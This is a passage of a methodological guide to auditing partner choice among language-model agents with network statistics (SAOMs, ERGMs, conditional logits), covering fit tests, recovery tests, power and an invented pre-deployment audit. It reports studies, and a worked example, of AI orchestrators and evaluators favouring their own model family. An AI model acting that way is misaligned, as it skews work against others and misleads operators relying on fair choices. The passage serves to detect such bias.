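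A model can improve on one feature while getting worse on another. When Hunter and colleagues added only a term for numbers of friends to the simplest model, the new model matched those numbers better but matched the distances worse. Their full model worked in many of the smaller schools but failed in the largest, which had 2,209 pupils, where it produced too few long paths. An auditor who scales up a society should therefore repeat the check at the new size.

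### Combining the features into one test

Judging each count separately can be misleading, because the counts in a network tend to move together. For SAOMs, Lospinoso and Snijders (2019), in *Goodness of fit for stochastic actor-oriented models*, combine them into a single number, the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = (*a* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − *m*)

Here *a* is the list of observed counts and *m* is the list of average counts across the simulated networks. The covariance matrix *S* records how much each count varies between simulations and how the counts vary together.

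Suppose the simulated networks have an average of 20 agents without clients, with a standard deviation of 4, and 8 agents with at least ten clients, with a standard deviation of 2. The two counts have a correlation of 0.8, because when more agents have no clients, the others have more clients on average. The observed network has 26 agents without clients and 5 with at least ten. Each count is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, but *D* is 22.5, because the simulated networks almost never have so many agents without clients and so few with at least ten. If the observed network had 11 agents with at least ten clients instead of 5, each count would be just as far from its average, but *D* would be only 2.5.

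The p-value is the share of simulated networks whose distance is larger than the observed network's. A low value indicates a poor fit. With 1,000 simulations, a p-value of 0.001 means the observed network is still within the cloud of simulated ones, though at its edge. A p-value of exactly 0 means it lies outside the cloud, possibly far outside, so Lospinoso and Snijders advise taking the difference between 0.001 and 0 seriously.

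### Why a high p-value doesn't prove the mechanism

A high p-value means only that the chosen features gave no evidence against the model. In a small simulation study, Lospinoso and Snijders generated networks with closure, popularity or homophily, then fitted a model that left that effect out. Each effect was strong enough that a test aimed directly at it would detect it about 80% of the time. They ran four fit tests, covering incoming ties, outgoing ties, triads and distances. If the model failed any test, an automatic procedure added the effect that seemed most likely to improve the fit.

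| Effect left out | Data sets that passed all four tests | Procedure added the right effect | Procedure added a wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Popularity | 22% | 76% | 2% |
| Homophily | 92% | 1% | 7% |

The tests almost always missed homophily because none of the features involved the attribute that the agents were matching on. An audit of homophily should therefore include the number of ties from each family to every other family. Once the model contains a same-family term, its total number of within-family ties matches the observed total by construction, so comparing the two no longer tests the fit. The auditor can instead count triangles within and between families, or count incoming ties separately for each family.

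These results come from networks of only 50 actors. Xu and Reinert noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically studied how reliably such distance tests accept correct models and reject wrong ones.

### Two explanations for one tailor shop

Sometimes two explanations fit the same network about equally well. In *Stochastic Actor Oriented Model with Random Effects*, Ceoldo, Snijders and Wit reanalysed friendships among 39 workers in a Zambian tailor shop, which Bruce Kapferer had recorded twice, seven months apart, in 1965 and 1966. The number of outgoing friendship ties varied greatly between workers, ranging from 0 to 21 in the second wave, with an average of 3.8.

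A standard SAOM gives every actor the same density weight. Ceoldo and his co-authors instead gave each worker a separate weight, made up of a common value and a random deviation, called a random effect, and estimated how much these deviations vary. This matters for closure because very active workers close many triangles by chance.

The criterion used to compare the models measures the mismatch between simulated and observed networks on nine features and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

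| Model | Same density weight for all | Density weight varies by worker |
|---|---|---|
| Without closure | 724.9 | 171.0 |
| With closure | 219.0 | 86.7 |
| With closure, and with active workers becoming more active | 85.7 | Did not converge |

A model with varying activity but no closure (171.0) fits better than one with closure but no varying activity (219.0). The paper's abstract therefore calls varying activity a serious alternative to transitivity (triadic closure). The detailed results support a weaker conclusion, because adding varying activity lowers the closure weight from 0.19 to 0.13 but the weight remains significant (*p* = 0.028), and leaving closure out makes the fit clearly worse.

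Two models nearly tie, at 86.7 and 85.7. In the first, workers differ in how readily they form friendships, for reasons the data don't record. In the second, having many friends leads a worker to make more friends. The data can't separate these explanations, and a model that included both didn't converge because their terms use nearly the same information.

A fit test on the numbers of outgoing ties did not help choose among the models. Six of the seven fitted models passed at the 5% level, including one with no status terms, whose criterion was 789.3.

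### Rerunning the society

An auditor can rerun a simulated society, which Kapferer couldn't do with the tailor shop. To separate the two explanations, the auditor starts every rerun without ties and keeps each agent's model and persona the same. If the same agents become the most active each time, they probably differed from the start. If the most active agents change from run to run, it is more likely that activity leads to more activity.

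Reruns also allow a stricter test of fit, because the auditor can compare a set of observed networks with a set of simulated ones instead of checking whether one observed network falls within the simulated range. Suppose a fitted model predicts an average of 20 agents without clients, with a standard deviation of 4, while the society averages 23. A single run would usually fall well within the predicted range. The average of 30 reruns has a standard error of about 0.7, so a gap of three agents would be clear evidence of misfit.

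The spread across reruns should also match the spread across simulated networks. If the number of agents without clients has a standard deviation of 8 across reruns but 4 across simulated networks, the model is missing something that makes the runs differ. For example, the effects of early chance events may grow over time, as in the song experiment. If the reruns are more alike than the simulated networks, the agents probably choose more predictably than the model assumes.

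For a fair comparison, the reruns should start from copies of the agents saved at the first wave, because that is where a SAOM starts. The auditor should also fit the model to some of the runs and compare it with different runs. A model fitted to one unusual run will reproduce what was unusual about it, and would then seem to fail even if its formula were correct.

With a conditional logit, the auditor can keep the society's software unchanged and use the fitted formula instead of the language model to make the choices. The search tool, turn order and consent rules are then the same in both sets of runs, so any systematic difference must come from the formula.

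Xu and Reinert also mention a fit test for ERGMs that requires a large set of observed networks. Researchers who study people rarely have such a set, but an auditor can produce one by rerunning the AI agents.

### Failures to expect with language-model agents

Some kinds of misfit are especially likely with agents. Experiments have documented some of them, while others are inferences from how the agents and the statistical models work.

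| Failure | Symptom | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic choices | Huge weights with huge standard errors | Make the favoured feature compete with others | Documented |
| Extreme hubs | One agent has far more incoming ties than any simulated agent | Rule out exposure and name effects, then let attractiveness vary by agent | Documented |
| Errors shared by agents with the same underlying model | Results change with names or wording by more than the standard errors allow | Vary names and wording between runs, and base the errors on differences between runs | Shared quirks documented, effect on standard errors inferred |
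| Agents with different preferences | Agents differ more than the simulated ones do | Separate weights or random effects | Documented between models, inferred for agents on one model |
| Preferences that shift as the context fills | Early and late choices give different weights | Estimate weights by period and by memory length | Effect of past interactions documented, effect of context length inferred |

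**Near-deterministic choices.** Suppose 1,000 choosers each see two candidates, and all of them pick the one with more clients. If the model uses a feature that is 1 for that candidate and 0 for the other, a weight of 5 gives each choice a probability of 99.3%, and a weight of 10 gives it 99.995%. Raising the weight always improves the fit, so no finite weight is best, and the software stops at an arbitrary large value. If it stops at 15, the standard error is about 57, so the preference looks statistically insignificant even though every chooser followed it.

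Agents come close to this in practice, as all four models in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's baseline did when lists showed only tie counts. In the opposite case, where nobody picks a type, the weight goes towards minus infinity. Hunter and colleagues left out homophily terms for groups with no internal ties because the estimates would have been undefined. An audit that drops such a term without saying so could hide the clearest preference in the data.

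The auditor can report the raw share with a limit on the true rate instead. Neutral choosers in the personality experiment never picked the extraverted candidate in 150 trials, so the true rate is probably below 2%, if the trials were independent. Changing the lists so that the favoured feature comes with a disadvantage is more informative. For example, the auditor can give the candidate with fewer clients an increasingly better test score until choosers switch. Penalising large weights also produces a finite estimate, but its size depends partly on the penalty.

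**Extreme hubs.** A fit test can miss a hub like the ones in the early experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lospinoso and Snijders's simulation study counted how many actors had each number of incoming ties from one to five. An agent with 90 clients would not appear in any of these counts. Counting every possible number of clients separately doesn't work either, because most counts would be zero in every simulation and the software couldn't invert the covariance matrix. Grouping the high numbers together and checking the largest number of incoming ties separately works better.

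If a hub remains after the auditor has randomised names, list order and exposure, the popularity term may level off too early to produce it. Making the term level off more slowly can help, but may also make an ERGM degenerate. The auditor should report the weights with and without the hub, because a single agent can determine the popularity weight.

**Correlated errors.** Standard errors are usually calculated as if whatever the statistical model leaves out varies randomly from one choice to the next. But agents that run on the same language model may share a quirk, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for certain letter combinations in names. If the unexplained parts of any two choices have a correlation of just 0.01, 2,000 choices contain about as much information as 95 independent ones. The true standard error is then 4.6 times the reported one, and adding more agents of the same kind barely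 reduces it.

If a language model has a quirk in how it responds to particular names or profile wording, reruns with the same names and profiles will not reveal it, because the quirk pushes every run in the same direction. The auditor has to draw new names and profile wording for each run and calculate the margin of error from the differences between runs. To find out whether a result holds beyond one language model, the auditor needs to repeat the audit with several.

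**Different preferences.** Opposite preferences can cancel out. If half of the agents pick partners from their own family 70% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time, the overall share is 50%, and the model will show no homophily when the families are equally common on the lists. The auditor can see the difference by comparing individual agents. With 20 choices each, their own-family shares would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 if all of them chose at random. To capture this, the auditor has to let the homophily weight vary between agents or estimate it separately for each type of agent. Letting only the density weight vary, as in the tailor shop, would not capture it.

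*Actor Heterogeneity and Explained Variance in Network Models* (Klein and Kauermann, 2022) adds random effects to ERGMs for how readily each node sends and receives ties. The log-odds of a tie from agent *i* to agent *j* become the usual sum plus δᵢ + φⱼ, where δᵢ is the sender's effect and φⱼ the receiver's. The paper's approximate estimation method can handle a Facebook network of about 4,000 people and nearly 90,000 friendships.

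Klein and Kauermann also measure how well known attributes explain the variation between nodes. In data on the international arms trade, adding attributes such as a country's gross domestic product reduced the random effects. An auditor could add rank and see how much the differences in φ shrink. The random effects don't identify the cause of any remaining differences, which could be quality, reply speed or an attractive name.

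**Shifting preferences.** As an agent's context fills with past messages and results, its choices may change, as they did in Chen's experiments after several rounds of sharing points. A model with constant weights averages over this change. Suppose agents pick their own family 70% of the time in the first 500 choices and 50% of the time in the next 500. The fitted model predicts 60% throughout, which matches the total exactly, so comparing totals would not reveal the change.

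*Goodness of fit of relational event models* (Boschi and Wit, 2024) presents a test that can detect this without simulation. After each event, the analyst subtracts the model's predicted value for a feature from the observed value and adds the difference to a running total. If the model is right, the total fluctuates around zero. In the example, it climbs to 50 by the middle of the run and then returns to zero. Chance would typically move it by only about 8 at the midpoint. Boschi and Wit developed the test for relational event models and applied it to 57,791 emails among employees of a Polish manufacturer, but the same calculation works for logged choices.

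With at least three waves, RSiena can test whether SAOM weights differ between periods. Neither test shows whether the full context caused the change, because the network and the candidates also changed. The auditor can find out by giving the same candidate lists to saved copies of the agents, some with their complete memory and some with a shortened one.

### Using an AI system to find a model that fits

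When a model fits badly, the analyst must decide which terms to change. Even with 12 available terms, one of them required, there are 2,048 possible models. *Forge* describes a system that uses a language model to propose terms and separate statistical software to test them.

The language model, GPT-5.4 in the main experiments, receives a summary of the network and a description of its setting, and proposes up to three statistical models. The software fits them, discards those that fail basic checks and simulates 100 networks from each of the rest. It scores each model by its largest mismatch, which is the difference in standard deviations between an observed feature and its simulated average. The language model then receives the largest mismatches and suggests adding, removing or replacing one term. The software keeps the change only if the score improves. This continues for up to four rounds.

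On the Enron email network, for example, the first three changes failed the basic checks. The fourth, which accounted for differences in activity between job roles, reduced the worst mismatch from 73.9 to 29.4 standard deviations.

Sun and Kejriwal, who built Forge, tested it on 16 networks against five simpler methods, three of which prompted the same language model directly. Forge improved on the best of them in 13 networks and tied in three, with a median improvement of 24.8%. It could not have done worse, because its starting candidates included their models. Even so, in 11 of the 16 networks, the final model missed at least one feature by more than five standard deviations, so an auditor should not rely on that model's coefficients.

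Sun and Kejriwal also generated 60 networks from known models. Forge recovered exactly the right terms in 78.3% of them, compared with 50% for a single prompt with examples and 13.3% for a single prompt without examples. This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than a real audit because Forge had at most five terms to choose from and the correct model was always among the options. They also used these 60 networks to choose the language model, which may have made the result slightly too favourable.

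The main danger of any such search is that it continues until a model fits by chance. If each of 20 wrong models has an independent 10% chance of passing a fit test, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. On the 16 networks, Forge used the same score to choose the final model and to report its success, so some of the improvement may be due to luck.

Searching by hand carries the same risk. In an example from Lospinoso and Snijders, an automatic rule first added a closure term that looked highly significant. Two steps later it added a second closure term, and the first was no longer significant. They call this kind of search without theory an extreme case and don't recommend it in practice.

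In a simulated society, the auditor can search for a model using one set of runs and test the chosen model on fresh ones. The auditor should fix the list of terms before the search and always include the tendency under audit, because a model may pass the fit tests without it. If several models fit the fresh runs, the auditor should report the homophily weight from each. If the weight is large in some and close to zero in others, only a randomised choice experiment can settle the question.

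## Testing the method on known preferences and comparing agents

A model can fit a network well and still give the wrong weights. An auditor can find out how often this happens with a recovery test, which runs the whole procedure on simulated agents with known preferences and checks whether the analysis recovers those preferences.

### How the test works

As in the fit test for the conditional logit, the auditor keeps the society's software but replaces each language model with a short script that chooses by the conditional logit formula. This time, the auditor sets the formula's weights instead of estimating them. The auditor runs this society many times and fits the model used for the real agents to each run. To test an ERGM or a SAOM, the auditor uses only the snapshots, not the log.

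The three most important results are bias, coverage and the false-alarm rate. Bias is the average estimate minus the true weight. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true weight. The false-alarm rate is the share of estimates that are statistically significant when the true weight is zero, and it should be about 5%. With 200 runs, chance alone can move coverage about three points above or below 95%, so 85% would be a cause for concern but 92% would not.

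In the first round, the scripts should choose partners exactly as the model assumes. If the analysis fails then, the code has an error or the society is producing too little data. In later rounds, the auditor breaks one assumption at a time. The scripts can follow a tendency that the model leaves out, or remember which partners did good work and return to them. The auditor can also start high-ranking agents with more ties, so that rank and popularity are correlated.

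The numbers in this table are invented. Each row stands for 200 simulated societies.

| What the scripts do | Weight tested | True value | Average estimate | Coverage | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore family, as the model allows | Homophily | 0 | 0.00 | 95% | 5% |
| Prefer their own family, as the model allows | Homophily | 0.40 | 0.41 | 94% | 88% |
| Ignore family but close triangles, which the model leaves out | Homophily | 0 | 0.22 | 61% | 39% |
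| Ignore family but return to good partners, which the model leaves out | Homophily | 0 | 0.12 | 85% | 15% |
| Prefer high rank, which has a correlation of 0.9 with popularity | Status | 0.40 | 0.41 | 95% | 27% |

The method works in the first two rows. In the third, the model detects homophily in 39% of societies that have none, so the auditor needs to add a closure term. The false-alarm rate in the fourth row is lower, at 15%, but it would rise to about 83% with ten times as much data, because the estimate would still average 0.12 while its standard error shrank.

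The estimates in the last row are unbiased, but the correlation between rank and tie counts makes the standard error 2.3 times as large, so most societies show no significant status effect. The significant estimates overstate the effect, because with a standard error of 0.30 an estimate has to reach 0.59 to be significant, almost one and a half times the true value. Randomising rank and tie counts separately removes the correlation.

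A related check is whether the data can distinguish rival models. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, a study of how people learn from each other, simulated data from each of its models and then fitted every model to every data set. A model is identifiable if it fits its own simulated data best. An auditor could do the same with one society of agents scripted to follow only tie counts and another scripted to follow only rank. If the tie-count model often fits the second society better than the rank model does, the design can't distinguish the two.

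Recovery tests reveal only the failures that the auditor scripted, and a language model may choose partners in a way that none of the scripts imitates.

### False alarms in published tests

In *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily*, Zachrison, Iwashyna and colleagues (2016) used simulated people to test generalized estimating equations, a regression method for repeated measurements. The method detected influence in all 1,000 runs where people influenced each other, but also in 91 of the 1,000 runs where they didn't. Suppose an auditor uses it to test 1,000 traits, only 100 of which spread between agents. At the same 9.1% false-alarm rate, the method would flag those 100 and about 82 others, so about 45% of its findings would be wrong.

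Daza and Kreuger (2021) ran such a test for SAOMs in *Agent-Based Models for Assessing Complex Statistical Models*. They simulated individuals who follow simple rules and analysed the results with SIENA, the family of software that includes RSiena. SIENA did not estimate selection (the choice of similar partners) and influence equally well. Even under very simple assumptions, they could generate data for which the selection estimates were highly sensitive to a misspecified model. An audit of homophily measures selection, so the scripts in a recovery test should sometimes violate the model's assumptions.

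Omitting a single term from an ERGM can lead to wrong conclusions. *Exponential random graph model parameter estimation for very large directed networks* (2019) tested an estimation method on simulated networks, including some in which an effect was zero. When the model included a term for mutual ties within a group but not the basic term for ties within a group, coverage of the zero effect fell to 89%, a false alarm rate of 11%. An auditor who wants to know whether agents reciprocate more within their own family should therefore keep the same-family term in the model, even if it isn't of interest.

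### How many agents, waves and societies

A method without bias can still miss real effects if its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, is low. In *Statistical Power in Longitudinal Network Studies* (2020), Stadtfeld, Snijders and colleagues estimate power for SAOMs by simulating 200 data sets for each study design, fitting the model to each one and counting the significant results.

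The first example is a fictitious population of 120 people in four neighbouring communities. People prefer friends with similar opinions (a weight of 1.5) and also adopt their friends' opinions (a weight of 0.8).

| People observed | Waves | Homophily detected | Influence detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 34.5% | 10% |
| 30 | 5 | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| 60 | 3 | 99.5% | 34.5% |
| 120 | 2 | 99.5% | 34.5% |
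| 120 | 5 | 100% | 97.5% |

Influence is harder to detect because each wave records only one opinion per person but many possible ties. The smaller designs also cover only part of the population, which distorts some weights. With 60 people and three waves, the estimated weight on distance averaged −1.18 instead of the true −2.5, although the estimate for homophily was almost correct at 1.55. An auditor who can see only some of a platform's agents can expect similar distortions.

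The second example, which covers 742 pupils in 21 schools observed twice, has weaker effects and less encouraging results. With complete data, the model detected a homophily weight of 0.4 in 30% of simulations and a weight of 0.6 in 53%. When about a fifth of the pupils were missing from each wave, the detection rate for 0.6 fell to 19%. When 8.5% of the pupils were replaced between waves, only about 80% of the models converged and the tests had almost no power. Operators who retire and replace agents during an audit may cause the same problem.

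For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true weight has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Stadtfeld and colleagues suggest, as a very rough guide for sparse networks, that the information about tie choices grows in proportion to

number of agents × average number of ties × (number of waves − 1)

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of this product. In the school example, raising the power to detect a weight of 0.6 from 53% to 80% would take 1.9 times as much information, or about 40 schools instead of 21.

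Suppose a pilot society of 100 agents with ten ties each, observed in three waves, gives a same-family weight with a standard error of 0.25. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 0.2, so the standard error has to fall to about 0.07. That takes 13 such societies, or seven that run twice as long and have five waves each. Adding waves by dividing the original run into shorter periods would provide less information than extending it.

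These numbers assume that every society has the same true weight. If the weight varies between societies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the auditor needs 17 of the shorter societies or 11 of the longer ones. Even with unlimited agents and waves, the auditor would need at least five societies. A randomised choice experiment needs much less data. As in the experiment on rank, about 1,000 logged choices from balanced lists of ten give a standard error of 0.07.

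Auditors should calculate statistical power before the audit. Stadtfeld and colleagues warn against using power calculations afterwards to interpret a result that wasn't significant, because the confidence interval already shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the interval for homophily runs from −0.1 to 0.5, the audit has not shown that the agents lack a preference for their own family.

### Why equal preferences can give unequal coefficients

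Operators often want to compare two language models, or an old and a new version of one. Fitting the same statistical model to both and comparing the homophily coefficients can be misleading.

In *The Problem of Scaling in Exponential Random Graph Models*, Duxbury (2023) shows that ERGM coefficients also depend on how much variation the model leaves unexplained. Unmeasured features can change a coefficient even if they are uncorrelated with the measured ones. Duxbury concludes that analysts can't compare coefficients, including those for homophily, between models or read them as effect sizes.

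A conditional logit has the same problem. Suppose two versions of an agent choose between a candidate from their own family and one from another, and both versions add 0.8 to the score of the candidate from their own family. The old version responds to nothing else and picks its own family 69% of the time. The new version also responds to writing style, which the auditor didn't record and which adds 2 to the score of one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The new version picks its own family 94% of the time when style favours that candidate and 23% of the time when it doesn't, or 59% overall. A model without style estimates a homophily weight of 0.80 for the old version and 0.35 for the new one.

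The new version does pick its own family less often, which may be all the operator needs to know. But to measure how much quality an agent gives up to stay within its family, the operator should divide the family weight by the test-score weight. Unexplained variation shrinks both weights by roughly the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes.

Network size also affects coefficients. According to *Adjusting for Network Size and Composition Effects in Exponential Random Graph Models*, an ERGM by default keeps the share of possible ties constant as a network grows. But agents usually keep a similar number of ties. If each agent has 20 ties, the coefficient for ties in a model with no other terms is −1.4 in a society of 100 and −3.9 in a society of 1,000, even though agents in the larger society are no less willing to connect. The paper proposes a correction term that keeps the average number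 of ties per agent steady.

*Scaling bias in pooled exponential random graph models* found that when networks are pooled and their unexplained variation differs, the estimated coefficient can have the wrong size, significance or even direction. An auditor who pools societies that run on different language models could face this problem. Comparing changes in probability instead of coefficients greatly reduced the bias.

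### From a coefficient to a change in probability

An auditor can calculate a marginal effect, or change in probability, directly from a weight. If a candidate has a chance *p* of being chosen, and a feature adds β to its score while everything else stays the same, the change is

*p*(1 − *p*)(e^β − 1) / [1 + *p*(e^β − 1)]

*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* uses this formula for SAOMs, and it also holds for a conditional logit. The effect of a weight depends on how many candidates are on the list. The table shows this for the same-family weight of 0.43 from the two-family example, when all candidates start out equally attractive and one then joins the chooser's family.

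| Candidates on the list | Chance before | Chance after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.5% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 |

An audit that reports a change in probability should therefore also describe the lists. With a full log, the auditor can calculate the change for every candidate on every list and report the average.

### Leaving out an effect

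Gotthardt and Steglich, who developed these measures for SAOMs, tested how robust the measures are to leaving an effect out of the model. They simulated networks of 50 actors, then fitted each one with and without one of the effects that had shaped it. In the first experiment, with 107 networks, the missing effect was a feature of pairs that was unrelated to the initial network. In the second, with 115 networks, it was homophily. The table shows how each estimate changed on average when the model left the effect out.

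| Estimate | Unrelated feature left out | Homophily left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to change a tie, per actor | +43% | +43% |
| Reciprocity: weight | −23% | +13% |
| Reciprocity: change in probability at one step | −30% | +40% |
| Reciprocity: change in probability over the whole period | +1% | +95% |
| Closure: weight | −24% | −12% |
| Closure: change in probability at one step | −22% | −10% |
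| Closure: change in probability over the whole period | −4% | +20% |

Without the unrelated feature, the actors' choices look more random, so the weights shrink. The model compensates with more chances for actors to change their ties, which almost cancels out the smaller weights over the whole period.

Gotthardt and Steglich therefore describe the whole-period measure as the most stable one for comparing models of the same data. The second experiment limits that claim, because leaving homophily out of the model nearly doubled the apparent effect of reciprocity over the period, a far larger error than in the weight itself. Similar actors tend to choose each other, which looks like a response to being chosen when the model has no term for similarity. In an audit, missing features are often related to the ones under study, so converting weights to probabilities is no substitute for including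 the right terms.

*Evolution of networks in virtual reality* also notes that a high estimated rate may indicate a misspecified model. In a simulated society, the auditor can check the estimated rate against the log, which records how many chances each agent had to change partners. If each agent had seven chances and the model estimates ten, the model has probably left something out.

### When two effects reinforce each other

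The relationship between two effects can also look different in probabilities than in weights. Gotthardt and Steglich analysed friendships among 129 pupils in Scotland, recorded in three waves about a year apart. The weights were 2.59 for reciprocity, 1.24 for each shared friend and −0.56 for the combination of the two. The negative weight for the combination suggests that a shared friend matters less when the other pupil has already named the chooser as a friend.

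| | Forming a tie | Keeping a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability at one step | 0.43% | 88.1% |
| Effect of reciprocity, in points | +3.9 | +21.4 |
| Effect of one more shared friend, in points | +1.0 | +7.4 |
| Extra effect of the combination, in points | +2.8 | −12.9 |

For new ties, reciprocity and a shared friend together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. If a pupil has a 0.1% chance of naming a particular stranger, reciprocity alone raises it to 1.3% and one shared friend alone raises it to 0.3%. Adding the two effects would give about 1.6%, but the model gives 2.6% when both are present. The weight on the combination is negative because the model would give roughly 4.4% without it.

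The result for keeping ties is less secure. The main model assumes that a shared friend has the same weight whether a pupil is forming a tie or keeping one. When Gotthardt and Steglich estimated separate weights, the weights for keeping ties were 0.05 (standard error 0.19) for a shared friend and −0.11 (standard error 0.25) for the combination of a shared friend and reciprocity. The apparent substitution between reciprocity and shared friends may therefore come from the assumption of equal weights. The separate weights for new ties still imply that the two effects reinforce each other.

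### Comparing two versions of an agent

Average marginal effects depend on the situations the agents face. If each version runs in its own society, its choices shape the network, and the two versions soon see different candidates. Gotthardt and Steglich argue that marginal effects should differ between data sets when the environments differ. To compare preferences, the auditor needs to keep the environment the same by giving both versions the same saved lists and, if they have memory, the same memories.

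The auditor then fits a separate model to each version's choices and calculates the average change in probability on those common lists. If the experiment randomised family labels, the auditor doesn't need a model and can simply compare how often each version picks candidates with its own label with how often it picks the others.

Showing that two versions of an agent differ requires a test of the difference between their effects. Suppose a shared label raises the chance of being chosen by six percentage points with the old version and three with the new one, each with a standard error of two. The difference is three points with a standard error of 2.8, so the versions may not differ at all. These results don't show that the update removed the preference, even though only the old version's effect is statistically significant. Detecting a difference of a given size takes about twice as many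 choices per version as detecting an effect of that size in one version, unless the shared lists make the two results vary together.

The auditor can check this comparison with real agents as well as scripts by comparing a version with itself. Each batch of choices should use new names and profile wording, and two batches from the same version should differ significantly only about 5% of the time. If they differ significantly more often than that, the standard errors are too small, or the provider has changed the model between batches.

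## Running the audit before deployment

Gao and colleagues found that orchestrating agents delegated to their own vendor's models at 1.5 to 3.7 times the chance rate. Ordinary performance tests would have shown little about how these agents chose, so an operator who cares about partner choice has to test it directly. The experiment had five versions, which differed in what the orchestrators could learn about the other models. The quality of the finished work hardly changed between versions, but the share of delegations that went to the model with the best record for the task ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%.

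In this invented example, a company plans to run many copies of an orchestrator built on a model from family A. For each job, the orchestrator hires one of ten candidates, five from family A and five from family B. Each candidate's profile shows its family, a test score and the number of jobs it has completed. The company suspects that the orchestrator favours candidates from its own family.

### Stating the harm in advance

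The auditor first writes down which patterns would be harmful and how large they would have to be. The company names three:

- When two candidates are equally good, the orchestrator picks the one labelled as family A more than 53% of the time.
- The share of agents with no work in the latest 200 jobs is more than 10 percentage points higher in family B than in family A.
- With the labels hidden, the orchestrator picks family A's proposals at least 3 points more often than a reference agent from another family does.

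Statistics can't supply these thresholds, because they depend on how much unfairness and lost competition the company will accept.

The decision rule compares each threshold with a 95% confidence interval. A pattern counts as harmful if the whole interval is above the threshold and acceptable if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the verdict is "cannot tell". A significance test alone would be a poor rule because even a trivial preference can be significant in a very large audit, while a small audit can miss a serious one.

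An audit that covers many questions will raise some false alarms. To guard against this, Del Giudice and colleagues reported a split between groups only if all four tests passed after a correction for multiple testing. By this rule, agents split in all 24 main experiments with visible family labels and in none of the 12 without them. Such a strict rule can miss weak effects, and before deployment, missing an effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. The company therefore judges each question separately and commits to publishing all the answers.

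The auditor also fixes the terms of the conditional logit: the family label, the logarithm of completed jobs, the test score, the list position, and whether this orchestrator has hired the candidate before. The auditor can omit reciprocity and triadic closure because the candidates can't hire anyone. The auditor then runs a recovery test with scripted agents to confirm that the planned number of runs is enough to detect effects of the stated sizes.

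### Swapping the labels

For the first question, the auditor creates 1,000 pairs of profiles with equal test scores and job counts. The auditor shows each pair to fresh copies of the orchestrator twice, swapping only the family labels the second time. The auditor uses 20 wordings of the prompt and profiles, with 50 pairs for each.

In 700 pairs, the orchestrator picks the same candidate both times, so the label makes no difference. It picks whichever candidate is labelled family A in 210 pairs, and whichever is labelled family B in 90. Candidates labelled A therefore win 56% of the 2,000 choices. The standard deviation of this share between wordings is 4.5 points, which gives an interval from 54% to 58%. The whole interval is above 53%, so the preference is harmful.

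Family A's name might have a good reputation. To check, the auditor gives the same pairs to a reference agent from a third family, C, which picks the A label 51% of the time, so reputation explains little of the result. The auditor could also tell some copies of the orchestrator that they run on family B. If they then favoured the B label, they would be favouring whichever family they believed was their own.

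For the third question, about how the families write, the auditor has agents from both families write proposals from the same facts and then removes the labels. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) similarly had models compare résumés derived from the same human original. The models consistently favoured their own versions over human ones, but the results varied much more when another model had written the other version.

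In the invented case, the orchestrator picks family A's proposals 52% of the time and the reference agent picks them 50% of the time, a difference of 2 points with an interval from −2 to 6. Because the interval includes the threshold of 3, the auditor cannot tell whether the orchestrator has a harmful preference for its own family's writing. If the estimate stayed at 2 points, the auditor would need about 16 times as much data to bring the upper end of the interval down to 3. The reference agent may also be biased, so the auditor should add reference agents from different families.

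A preference for a model's own work can also reflect poor judgement. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model gets a question wrong, it may favour a wrong answer like its own, whoever wrote it. The auditor can therefore analyse the jobs the orchestrator can do itself separately from those it can't.

### Running repeated societies

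A swap test covers single choices. In deployment, every hire raises a candidate's job count, which later choosers see. If the label multiplies a candidate's odds by *w* and the popularity weight is γ, the ratio *R* of jobs per agent in family A to jobs per agent in family B settles where

*R* = *w* × *R*^γ, or *R* = *w*^(1/(1 − γ))

The swap test gives *w* = 56/44, or 1.27. With no popularity effect, family A gets 56% of the jobs. At a popularity weight of 0.5, its share rises to 62%, and at 0.8 it rises to 77%. At a weight of 1 or above, the ratio never settles and family A's lead keeps growing.

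The auditor runs 40 societies with 100 candidates and 2,000 jobs each. The software assigns family labels at random when each society starts and keeps them fixed. This step can go wrong in small pools. In some of their groups of nine, Del Giudice and colleagues had families of four, three and two agents and gave every agent a false label. To keep the number of each label the same, they had to give all members of one family the same false label, so the false groups overlapped with the real ones.

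In the latest 200 jobs of the invented societies, 10% of the agents labelled A and 23% of those labelled B have no work. The gap is 13 points, with an interval from 11 to 15, so it is harmful. An auditor who relied on the swap test alone would have expected a gap of about 7 points and judged it acceptable.

The conditional logit gives a popularity weight of 0.5. To check the fit, the auditor uses the fitted formula instead of the language model to make the choices, which produces a gap of 12 points. The auditor then removes each effect separately. The gap falls to about 7 points without the popularity effect and disappears without the label effect, so hiding the labels is the better fix. The auditor tests this fix in 40 new societies where the orchestrator sees no labels. The gap between the agents' real families is now 4 points, with an interval from 2 to 6.

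Exclusion can be much more severe than in this example. In Wang and colleagues' personality experiment, no chooser of any type ever hired the agreeable candidate. In a marketplace that displays past work, such a candidate would never build a record that could correct the first impression.

Records may also weaken the effect of a label. When an individual's record conflicted with its group's behaviour, the stronger models Chen tested relied on the record. A swap test that uses only new candidates may therefore overstate how much labels matter among established ones, so some pairs should have long records.

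The societies can't replace the swap test. If the auditor had kept the real labels and family A had done better work, the same gap could have come from sensible hiring. The fitted model can account for quality only as well as the test score measures it, but random labels remove this problem.

### The verdict

| Question | Harmful if | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the orchestrator favour the label of its own family? | Above 53% | 56% (54 to 58) | Harmful |
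| Do labels leave more of family B without work? | Gap above 10 points | 13 points (11 to 15) | Harmful |
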